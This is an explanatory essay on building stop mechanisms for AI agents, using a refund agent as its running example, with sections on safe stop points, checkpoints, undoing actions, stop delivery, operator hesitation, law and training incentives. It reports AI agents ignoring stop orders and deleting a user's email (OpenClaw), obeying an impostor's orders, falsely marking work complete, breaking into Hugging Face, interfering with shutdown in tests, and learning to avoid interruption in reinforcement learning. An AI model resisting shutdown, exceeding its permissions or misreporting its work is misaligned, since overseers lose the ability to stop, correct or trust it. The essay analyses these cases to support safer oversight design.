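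Grouping questions saves time because the responder has to understand the agent's work only once per group. Suppose this takes three minutes of each four-minute halt and the decision takes one. If agents asked their questions in pairs, 14 questions an hour would become seven halts of five minutes each, and the average wait would fall to 7 minutes. But an agent cannot collect all its questions before it starts. In one of Trinh and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. An agent that saves up questions also needs other work it can do without the answers.

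*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum workload for each responder. When halts exceed it, the company slows its agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds responders. The paper also recommends slipping known errors into the requests and counting how many the responders catch, to measure *d* under real working conditions. If responders catch 90% of the errors on a quiet morning but only 50% when the queue is long, the threshold for a $90 halt rises from 5% to 9%. An agent that still uses the morning's figure will then call responders when a halt is no longer worth its cost.

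## Building a halt that loses little work and leaves nothing half done

A responder who answers a halt within a minute may still need an hour to clean up after it. Suppose an online shop has recalled a kettle and its agent is refunding 400 customers. For each refund, the agent takes four seconds to look up the order and work out the amount. It then tells a payment service to pay, and two seconds later it records the confirmed payment in the shop's ledger. Finally, it spends four seconds emailing the customer. During the 137th refund, an operator notices that customers who paid in Canadian dollars are getting the same number of US dollars, and stops the agent.

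If the agent stops after the payment but before the ledger entry, the customer has the money but the ledger still shows it as owed. Whoever restarts the batch may then pay that customer twice.

### Where to stop

Toyota's fixed-position stop keeps the line running until the end of the current job, when no worker is halfway through a task. The refund agent can stop safely at any time except in the two seconds between the payment instruction and the ledger entry. A halt called at a random moment has a one-in-five chance of falling in that gap. If it does, the agent should carry on until it has updated the ledger. The agent can safely stop before sending the email, because it can send it later if the ledger shows that it has not gone out.

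The payment has already gone, so waiting those two seconds lets no more money out, while cutting the agent off immediately would leave the shop unsure whether it had paid. If the agent had instead sent all 400 refunds to the payment service in one file that took an hour to process, waiting for that action to finish would defeat the purpose of the halt. A designer should therefore split long actions into short ones.

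The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, makes a similar distinction between cutting the power and bringing a machine to a controlled stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the standard's three categories, which have rough equivalents for an agent:

| Category | What happens to the machine | What would happen to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | It loses its access immediately, whatever it is doing |
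| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop and then loses power | It reaches the next safe point and then loses its access |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | It reaches the next safe point and waits with its access intact |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, but category 2 is not. A machine that still has power can move again, and an agent that still has access to the payment service can pay again if a stray message or a software fault restarts it. Category 2 suits an agent that has stopped to ask a question. An operator who suspects a fault should normally use category 1, and keep category 0 for an agent that fails to stop or whose current action is causing the damage.

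Stopping a chemical process abruptly can cause an accident. *Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016) describes how workers at a factory near Milan shut down a reactor at the end of their shift, at six on a Saturday morning in July 1976, while distilling solvent from a batch of chemicals. The operating rules allowed them to stop only before removing any solvent, or after removing all of it and cooling the batch with water. They stopped after removing 15%, and the stirring stopped too. A study published five years later concluded that the upper walls of the reactor, still far hotter than the liquid, had heated a thin layer at its surface until a runaway reaction began. Six and a half hours after the shutdown, a safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin. It contaminated about 1,800 hectares, and 736 people eventually had to leave their homes. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also lists the interruption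 without stirring or cooling among the failings in *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*.

Nobody at the factory understood that mechanism, but following the rule would have protected them anyway. The motionless reactor looked safe but was dangerous. Designers should likewise list an agent's safe states in advance, especially because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state" without specifying what that means.

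### How much to stop

In the example, it is safer to stop all the payments than only the Canadian refunds, even though the operator has seen errors only in those. The operator doesn't yet know the cause, which might affect other customers in a less obvious way. If one order in ten is Canadian, a halt on Canadian refunds would delay about 26 of the 264 unfinished refunds, and a full halt also delays the other 238. Once the operator finds the cause, they can release the refunds it cannot have affected.

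Stopping more work than necessary for a few minutes costs less here than in a factory, because an idle agent isn't paid wages. It is more disruptive if other work is waiting for the agent's results. A queue of finished work then lets the later work continue, as a buffer of cars does between two segments of a line. If the shop's accounts team has a morning's refunds left to check, it can keep checking them while the agent is halted.

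A halt can cover one action, one tool, one agent or every agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. For the refund agent, it is probably most useful to stop only the payment tool, so that the agent can still read the orders and help find the customers it has overpaid. These options have to be built before anyone needs them. Perez recounts that when the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

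A narrow halt can mislead the person who answers it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) sets out four rules for agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build agents:

- While a person is deciding on an approval, no action that needs permission goes ahead.
- A rejected action never happens.
- After a restart, each action happens at most once.
- Once the operator has seen a stop or a timeout take effect, nothing further from that run gets through.

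The paper found no framework whose documentation warned that other actions can continue during an approval pause. If the refund agent asks a manager about one $900 refund and carries on with the rest, the shop loses no time. But a manager who thinks everything is waiting may take ten minutes to answer, during which 60 more refunds will go out.

Stopping an agent also may not stop work it has already started elsewhere. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists tasks delegated to other agents, actions scheduled for later, and programs that keep running on their own. The refund agent might have asked a second agent to write the emails and scheduled a midnight run to retry failed payments. To stop these too, the operator needs a record of everything the agent started. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of catching the right ones.

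Even developers who try to get this right find it difficult. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions in designing a harness, the program that turns a language model's replies into actions. One of its rules is that no new tool or request may start after a stop. Joshi's own harness passed a test of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stops. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 did not, and Joshi left five untested. This is one developer's assessment of one program, although developers have little reason to exaggerate their own programs' failures.

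### What to save

Whoever restarts the refund batch needs to know which refunds are complete, what the agent was about to do, and why it stopped. Joshi's harness records each action with outside effects before carrying it out. If the refund agent writes "about to pay order 8812" before it contacts the payment service, even a sudden halt leaves only one refund in doubt. The responder looks for an entry with no matching confirmation and checks that order with the payment service. A log written only after each payment would not show that the agent had started order 8812.

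A halt needs to save the details of the pending action. When an agent tries to use a tool that requires permission, the system in *SemaClaw* (2026) pauses before the tool runs and saves the tool's name, the proposed details and the agent's reason. If the agent has asked a question, the person's answer comes back in the same form as a tool's result, so the agent can continue from where it stopped.

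An operator who stops the agent has to supply the reason, because somebody else may be on duty when it restarts. The next responder can see what to check from a reason such as "Canadian refunds overpaid". Joshi requires exactly one recorded reason for the end of every run, since otherwise a run that finished looks the same as one that failed.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, should not bring back permissions that someone has since withdrawn. Otherwise, the refund agent could regain the access to payments that the operator had just taken away. *Agent libOS* (2026) checks permissions again when it starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint, and removes any that have expired or been revoked.

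How often the agent should save depends on how much work the shop is willing to repeat. If the agent saves after every 50 refunds, a halt loses about 25 refunds' work on average, or just over four minutes. If it saves after each refund, the average loss is five seconds. If each save takes a tenth of a second, saving after every refund adds about 40 seconds to the whole batch, which is worthwhile if more than about one batch in six is halted.

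The risk of repeating payments is a stronger reason to save often. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), LangGraph keeps everything up to the chosen checkpoint and reruns the later steps, including any tool calls. CrewAI normally saves after each task and does not repeat completed tasks. If a developer has set up the whole refund batch as one task, a halt during refund 137 leaves no checkpoint showing that the first 136 customers have their money, so the agent could start again from the first refund and pay them twice.

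A payment service can prevent duplicates by refusing a second payment with the same reference number, but only if the agent uses the same reference both times. In the experiments in *ACRFence* (2026), agents restored from a checkpoint wrote their requests differently, so the repeats got past the duplicate check. *ACRFence* uses a second language model to recognise that two differently worded requests mean the same thing. For refunds, it is simpler and more reliable to have ordinary software build the reference from the order number, so that the agent cannot vary it.

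### Undoing what has already happened

Restoring an agent's memory does not undo its actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting part of a conversation reverses neither a file change nor a sent message. Deleted text can also continue to influence the agent, because the computers that run language models save time by keeping intermediate results from text they have already processed. In an audit the paper describes, stored results from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case.

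Files are the easiest thing to restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the agent's working folder at every step and restores it together with the agent's memory. This removes files the agent created and brings back files it deleted. The method covers only the files it tracks. It can restore the shop's ledger if that is in the folder, but it can't recover money already paid to customers. Restoring only the ledger would make matters worse, because it would no longer show those payments.

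An action with no true reverse may still have a remedy. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga, an older database method that divides a long job into small steps and pairs each with an operation that makes up for it. Two agent systems summarised in *POLAR* (2026) use related ideas. SagaLLM prepares the remedies when it plans the work and applies them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to reverse. In the example, about 14 of the 136 completed refunds went to Canadian customers, and the remedy is to ask them for the difference back, though some will refuse or not reply.

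It is better to hold back such actions until a person or a system has checked them. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) have agents make changes to a trial copy of the files and put outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. The system checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. In 45 test tasks that each led to a forbidden result, an unprotected agent went ahead every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. It restored the files in about four milliseconds, and all 15 checks on resuming work succeeded.

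Those results show that the mechanism works, but the researchers tested their own system and used only five scripted cases for restoring files. Cordon also cannot retrieve anything it has released from the outbox. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds back irreversible actions and tries to compensate for reversible ones after a failure. It recovered more cleanly from deliberately introduced faults and added only microseconds to each tool call. It protects against irreversible mistakes only if someone has correctly labelled the action as irreversible.

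With an outbox, the refund agent could prepare all 400 payments in about 27 minutes. Software could then compare each amount and currency with the original payment and catch the Canadian error before any money left. The first customer would wait 27 minutes longer, a minor delay for a refund on a kettle.

Few systems offer even basic recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a way to reverse changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

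Restarting can also go wrong after a safe stop. Hailwood describes an emergency shutdown at a Mitsui chemical plant in Japan in 2012. An automatic system supplied nitrogen and emergency cooling water to a reactor while the stirring continued. About 70 minutes later, staff found the temperature had not dropped. They released the emergency system to return to the normal cooling water, which also cut off the nitrogen and stopped the stirring. The upper part of the reactor had no cooling coil and gradually heated up. The reactor exploded just over an hour and a half later, killing one person and injuring 21.

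Releasing a halted agent may likewise have several effects at once, such as sending hundreds of queued emails, restoring access to payments and restarting the midnight retries. The responder should see a list of these effects before releasing the halt, and also needs to confirm that someone has corrected the currency error, that the ledger matches the payment service, and that no colleague has refunded any of the waiting customers by hand.

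### If nobody answers

Suppose the agent asks about the $900 refund on Friday evening, after the manager has gone home until Monday. If there is a 5% chance that the refund is wrong, paying it without an answer has an expected cost of $45. If keeping the customer waiting costs the shop $10 in goodwill, the agent should wait. For a $20 refund with the same chance of error, the expected cost is $1, so the shop might prefer to pay. The manager should set these defaults beforehand so that the agent never has to treat silence as permission.

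The agent can hold the $900 refund over the weekend while it processes the others. A default is harder to choose when waiting does damage, for example if an agent controls the temperature of a cold store. According to *Safe AI Evaluation*, if a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take it over before the agent stops. In the cold store, an ordinary thermostat might be enough.

If the first responder does not answer, the question should go to a second, and the agent has to wait in a state that stays safe for as long as the wait may last. At Seveso, the workers left the reactor for a weekend, but it stayed safe for only six and a half hours.

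OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after agents it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios, when a monitoring system flags apparently dangerous activity by an agent, OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they are still unsure, they pause it, as workers do on Toyota's line. But someone still has to impose the pause, and in half an hour the refund agent would make 180 more payments. For an agent that fast, it makes more sense to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

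Perez describes a common arrangement in which a process plant also moves to its safe state if power or the control signal fails. A shop could copy this by making the agent's permission to pay expire every minute unless the monitoring system renews it. If that system failed, the agent could make at most about six more payments. Designers also have to look out for the reverse arrangement. *Safe AI Evaluation* gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

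### Getting the stop to the agent

In February 2026 an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and she could not stop it from her phone. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her inbox, and had told it to confirm with her before acting. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes what she told it afterward: "couldn't get you to stop until I killed all the processes on the host".

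The reports all rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They agree that she could not stop the agent remotely, but differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which has a machine-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete them.

Both of Yue's safeguards depended on the agent. Her instruction to ask first was in a conversation that the software later shortened, and her orders to stop were messages the agent could ignore. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) examines this kind of stop by placing a halt notice in the output of an agent's command and counting how many more commands the agent issues. That count is a useful test for any halt, but such a notice works only if the agent obeys it.

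Perez explains that an operator can stop an agent without its cooperation because a language model only produces text, and a separate program sends the email or deletes the file. The operator can stop that program by revoking its passwords, closing an account or cutting a connection. If Yue had been able to use her phone to withdraw OpenClaw's access to her email account, she would not have had to reach the computer.

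An agent also needs support from the surrounding program to halt itself. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents on a chat platform, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to stop its own processing.

Agents must also be unable to modify the shutdown controls or the records a shutdown relies on, according to *Safe AI Evaluation*. Separate safety equipment can still be compromised. Perez cites malware, found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, that attackers had built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

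For the refund agent, a stop button on the operator's phone could block payments at the payment service but still let the agent write to the ledger. The agent could then record any payment already on its way, and the program would end the run. If the program did not confirm within ten seconds that the run had ended, the operator's system would shut it down. The pre-payment log would show which refund, if any, the responder had to check. A team can test this on dummy accounts by stopping the agent at random moments and counting the payments that go out late, twice or without a record.

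A stop order also has to come from someone entitled to give it. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* that could not stop replying also mistook a stranger for its owner after he changed his display name to match, and it followed his orders to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access. A display name doesn't prove who sent an order, so the program should check that such an order came from a verified account before passing it on.

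Strict checks on who can halt an agent can delay a genuine stop. A colleague who sees the agent sending out wrong refunds may not have the operator's password. If a halt saves all the work and takes five minutes to reverse, the shop can let any employee call one and can record who did. It should let only a few people restart the agent, delete its files or change its permissions, because an impostor who can redirect refunds will do much more damage than one who can only pause them.

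### Andon cords for coding agents

Some programmers have built halts modelled explicitly on Toyota's. Hayashi, in *The Factory Must Grow (Part III)*, describes building one for a group of agents that write software. Over two weeks, the program that assigned their work had marked about a dozen requested features as complete although the agents had produced no code, because it treated a run that ended without an error as a success.

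Hayashi changed the program to require a verdict file from each agent and to check for actual changes to the code. An agent that suspects a wider problem can write "halt" in its verdict file and exit. The program then stops assigning work until a person has investigated and removed the lock. Agents used this several times in the first week. Hayashi estimates that a false alarm takes five minutes and a restart, and considers that worthwhile to avoid hidden damage.

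His halt follows the popular idea of the andon rather than Toyota's practice, because it always stops the assignment of new work, even if someone could solve the problem within a minute. This may suit one developer who can wait, but a company with hundreds of agents would probably need a way to call for help without stopping so much work.

Another tool, Andon, stops a coding agent from publishing its work after a failure and makes it ask "why" five times to find the cause, according to AI Productivity's *Andon Brings Toyota's Factory Floor Discipline to AI Coding Agents*. Blocking only publication is a sensible way to keep the halt narrow, because the agent can continue to work on its own copy of the code. But an agent can write five plausible answers without finding the cause, and the article gives no results for the tool.

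These accounts show that a programmer can build such a halt, but they are very weak evidence that it improves the work. Hayashi reports that his system stopped losing features, but he had also corrected the fault that closed them, limited retries and made the program abandon runs that changed nothing. He does not say how many halts were false alarms, how many faults the agents missed, or how the same agents performed without the cord. The agents also faced none of the pressure from deadlines and supervisors that a person deciding whether to stop them often faces.

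## Removing the penalty for stopping, for operators and for agents

An operator with a working stop button may still not press it. In the refund example the fault was plain, because Canadian customers were getting the wrong currency. Suppose instead the day's refund total only looks a little high. Stopping the agent will keep customers waiting for their money, and the operator may have to explain the delay to a manager. If the operator waits another hour, the total may turn out to be right, and nobody will ask about it.

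### Why operators hesitate

An operator may not know who decides whether to stop the agent. The shop's finance manager is responsible for refunds, its software team maintains the agent, and another company runs the language model. Each of them could stop the payments, so each can assume that someone else will, as the riders at Davis station may have done. An operator who asks around for permission loses time and has to defend a suspicion before checking it. A written rule can remove that step by naming the person on duty and letting them stop the agent without anyone's approval.

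Output targets can make every halt look like a failure. The agent takes ten seconds to process a refund, so it can process 2,880 in an eight-hour day. If the operator's target is 2,880, any halt means missing it. A target of 2,736, which is 5% lower, leaves room for 24 minutes of halts a day. Toyota makes the same allowance when it sets the pace of a line.

A long run of good work also makes a warning sign easier to dismiss. Suppose the agent gets 99 in 100 batches right, and an odd-looking total appears in 80% of faulty batches and 2% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 batches, 80 faulty and 198 sound batches will have an odd total. The chance that an odd total means a fault is 80 in 278, or 29%, well above the 5% at which a $90 halt was worthwhile in the earlier example. An operator who thinks only of the agent's record will put the chance at 1% and let the agent continue.

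*The Andon Cord* (Willis, 2015) gives a much more serious example from a book by Steven Spear. The space shuttle Columbia's wing was damaged just after launch in 2003. Investigators later counted at least eight requests to have the damage examined. Similar damage had done no harm on earlier flights, and NASA did not act on the requests. The shuttle was lost on its return.

Operators, like assembly workers, may also expect blame if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Even a successful halt can look unnecessary afterwards, because the damage it prevented never happened. The saved record of pending actions helps a responder work out which payments would have gone wrong. If the alarm was false, it is fair to judge the operator by whether the total looked odd at the time.

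### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and set aside 187 in which the AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Apologies, lawsuits and withdrawals that came after the harm was complete did not count as stops. In 2016, for instance, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop.

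Of the 241 stops that did occur, only 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system. Institutions imposed the others. Companies withdrew products, regulators and courts gave orders, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it. Including the 241 cases where someone did, people used an available stop only about 41% of the time. Some of the others may have hesitated for the reasons above, and some may never have noticed a problem. The coding does not distinguish between them.

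In the other 632 cases, a stop was possible in principle, but either there was no technical means of stopping the system or nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use or demand one. Perez sorted the cases by which of these was missing.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share in which authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
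| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System with little autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in different ways. Authority was usually missing for informational harms, such as fake images and defamation, while the technical means were usually missing for physical harms and agentic systems.

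Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, so the term includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agentic incidents that lacked a technical means, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The bottom row is therefore weak evidence about an agent that issues refunds.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first coding independently. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and decided the hard cases himself. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most incidents had no stop and even two careless coders would often both record that. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and ranges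 from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also rechecked 24 of the more difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

Perez coded harm from deepfakes spread through platforms as a lack of authority, while acknowledging that no technology can reliably screen such material in advance. A coder who gave more weight to that limitation would move many informational cases into the table's technical column.

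The 80% figure has a different weakness because it comes from a catalogue of harms, which leaves out most of the stops that worked. An operator who halts an agent in time seldom makes the news. The figure shows that harmful systems often run on unchecked, but not how often people stop a system that is starting to go wrong.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is meant to provide both the technical means to stop systems it classes as high-risk and a duty to use them. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to monitor it. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider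 and the authorities.

Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, machinery and vehicles, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk even then.

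Few other rules go as far. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two each from China and South Korea. That proportion understates how common such requirements are in law, because the forty include voluntary standards and company policies, and count thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots separately. But only three of the seven (the EU's, Vietnam's and one of South Korea's) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it.

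The AI Act leaves the stop button to the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. No public authority may press it, and a colleague who notices the fault first has no recognised role. The deployer may also have a duty to suspend a system that it cannot fully stop, because other firms control the model and the servers. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office alone supervises many of the systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can withdraw or recall them, but it must first investigate and reach a decision, which takes far longer than an agent needs to send the next payment.

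The law is equally vague about evidence. "Reason to consider" sets no threshold, and the deployer judges whether such a reason exists, using the provider's instructions. South Korean agencies can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and in Vietnam a serious incident triggers the duty to act. These conditions are clearer, but like the American rule for offshore workers, they don't cover a mere suspicion. None of the forty instruments specifies who may allow a stopped system to resume.

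Legal protection mainly covers people who report problems. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An operator who mistakenly pauses a refund batch over an odd total has reported neither a breach nor such a danger. The offshore rule comes closer to protecting that operator because it forbids punishment for the stop itself.

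A company can set its own rules for halting agents without waiting for legislators. It can authorize the operator on duty to halt an agent on suspicion, state that a false alarm will not count against the operator, and specify who decides on the restart.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

Training can lead an agent to avoid being stopped, even though it has no reputation to protect. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. If being stopped lowers that total, the program may learn behaviour that makes stops less likely.

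Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and fetching earns 1 because it matters more. On half of the outdoor trips it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the trip earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, an outdoor trip is worth on average

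0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside and neglects the work its owners value most. The preference reverses once people interrupt more than 40% of the trips. The robot can learn this without understanding what being switched off means.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins by having the program record an interruption as a different action that somebody imposed on the robot, not as a bad result of trying to carry a box. The records then show that carrying a box earns 1 and standing still in the rain earns 0.

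The learning method also has to use those records correctly. Q-learning, a standard method, bases a situation's value on the best action available there. Carrying a box earns 1, so being outside is worth 1 and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses what the robot actually did there, including what people made it do, so being outside is worth 0.5 and the robot stays in.

The methods differ in one term. After an action that earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*, each method moves its estimate of that action's value towards a target:

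- Q-learning: *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a*)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*Q* is the estimated value of an action in a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. "Max" picks the best of the possible actions *a*, and *a′* is the action the robot took next. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing *a′* with an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

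*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) calls a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The paper's proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents.

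These results don't automatically apply to today's agents. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model directly towards behaviour that earned more reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, but sometimes fixable with a simple modification.

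Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. If a team deleted every run in which an operator had stopped the refund agent over a currency error, the agent's way of handling currencies would appear to work every time in the remaining runs.

Rewarding the agent for each stop causes the opposite problem by giving it a reason to seek stops, when the aim is an agent that neither seeks nor avoids them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* explains that if a shutdown is worth 0, an agent gains by avoiding it when it expects a positive reward from continuing, and by causing it when it expects a negative one. A reward of 3 points per stop would make shutdown attractive whenever the agent expected less than 3 points from the rest of the task.

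An agent trained in this way learns nothing from the stop itself, even though the operator usually had a reason for it. The team has to teach that reason through the reward, so it should deduct points for the wrong payment and none for the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, which few teams could claim. They also point out that indifference to interruption is not enough when people schedule one, for example every night at 2 a.m. The agent should then arrange its work so that the pause does little damage, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

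Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so operators must be able to stop an agent without its consent. A heavier penalty in training cannot replace an independent stop. Perez cites a proof that no finite penalty can express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command, because a large enough reward for the task would outweigh the penalty.

### How a test can punish a halt

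Developers also use tests to compare agents and decide which version to release. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Stopping to ask a question then scores the same as paying the wrong customer. An agent with a 1% chance of success can expect 0.01 points if it tries and 0 if it halts, so it gets the best expected score by always trying, however doubtful it is.

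Let *s* be the chance of success, *h* the score for a halt, and *k* the points deducted for a harmful error. Trying is worth *s* − (1 − *s*) × *k* on average. Halting therefore scores better when

*s* < (*h* + *k*) / (1 + *k*).

| Score for a halt | Score for a harmful error | The agent does better to halt if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 0 | −4 | 80% |
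| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −4 | 90% |

Giving credit for every halt can be abused in a different way. If each halt earns half a point, an agent that stops at the beginning of every task scores 50%, more than an agent that completes 45% of the tasks and never halts. Paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain* prevent this.

The scores in the table assume that a halt ends the task, which it seldom does in real work. Suppose a responder's answer raises the agent's chance of success to 95%, and the test deducts 0.05 points for the responder's time. Asking then scores 0.90 on average. Even if errors still scored 0, an agent less than 90% sure of succeeding alone would do better to ask. A test can let the task continue after a halt by simulating a colleague who answers, as Trinh et al. did. It should also exclude waiting time, so that the agent doesn't lose points because the responder was busy.

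### Checking that halts are still normal

Graban, on Lean Blog, suggests asking whether anyone has used the stop in the past month and what happened to them when they did. If they were thanked and the team found something it would otherwise have missed, he considers the mechanism real. If a manager doesn't know the answer, Graban would fix that first.

A falling count of halts is as ambiguous as the falling number of pulls at NUMMI. Suppose a team's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a month, and halts fall from 30 in January to 10 in June. Other figures can help to tell whether the work has improved or people have stopped calling:

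| | January | June, if the work improved | June, if people stopped calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts per hundred tasks | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Halts that found a real problem | 12 of 30 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Faults that came to light later | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Share of known faults that a halt caught | 75% | 80% | 50% |

Like Amazon's 98%, the 90% in the last column may mean that people are waiting too long to call a stop, and the faults found later support this. The count of those faults is the most useful figure in the table, but it takes the longest to collect because customers may not complain for weeks.

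Willis retells a story from Mike Rother's book *Toyota Kata* about a Toyota plant where cord pulls dropped from 1,000 to 700 per shift. The chief executive called everyone together and said that either they were letting more defects through or the plant was not working to its full potential. If it had enough staff to handle 1,000 pulls, there should be 1,000. Willis doesn't name the plant or give a date. He also wrongly claims that every pull stops the line, so the details may have changed in the retelling.

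The executive's first explanation is the reason to investigate a falling count. His second is close to what Parker and Slaughter objected to, since it treats a line with few pulls as having spare capacity for managers to use up. A team that made 1,000 pulls a target would also make the count unreliable, because workers could reach it by pulling the cord when nothing was wrong. The two pulls a week at Ford's Dearborn plant show that a low count can have causes unrelated to quality.

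The team should report the share of halts answered within the time limit as well as the average response time, because people who wait too long for an answer have little reason to call again.

To find out what happened to operators who called a halt, a manager can compare how often each one stopped an agent before and after their first false alarm. If an operator who used to call two halts a month calls none in the next three months, the manager should ask them what happened rather than rely on their supervisor's account.

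Self-halts need to be counted separately, because a new version of the model can change how often an agent asks. The team can give each version the same tasks, some with essential facts removed, and compare how many of the missing facts each version asks about. The team will then see any drop before the new version handles real refunds.

Drills keep a rarely used stop familiar. According to Willis, Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its live servers at random. The engineers know this will happen and design for it. Each shutdown either exposes a hidden fault or confirms that the service can recover without customers noticing. A team could halt its agents at random in the same way, first on dummy accounts and then in live use, to check that they save their work and restart correctly.

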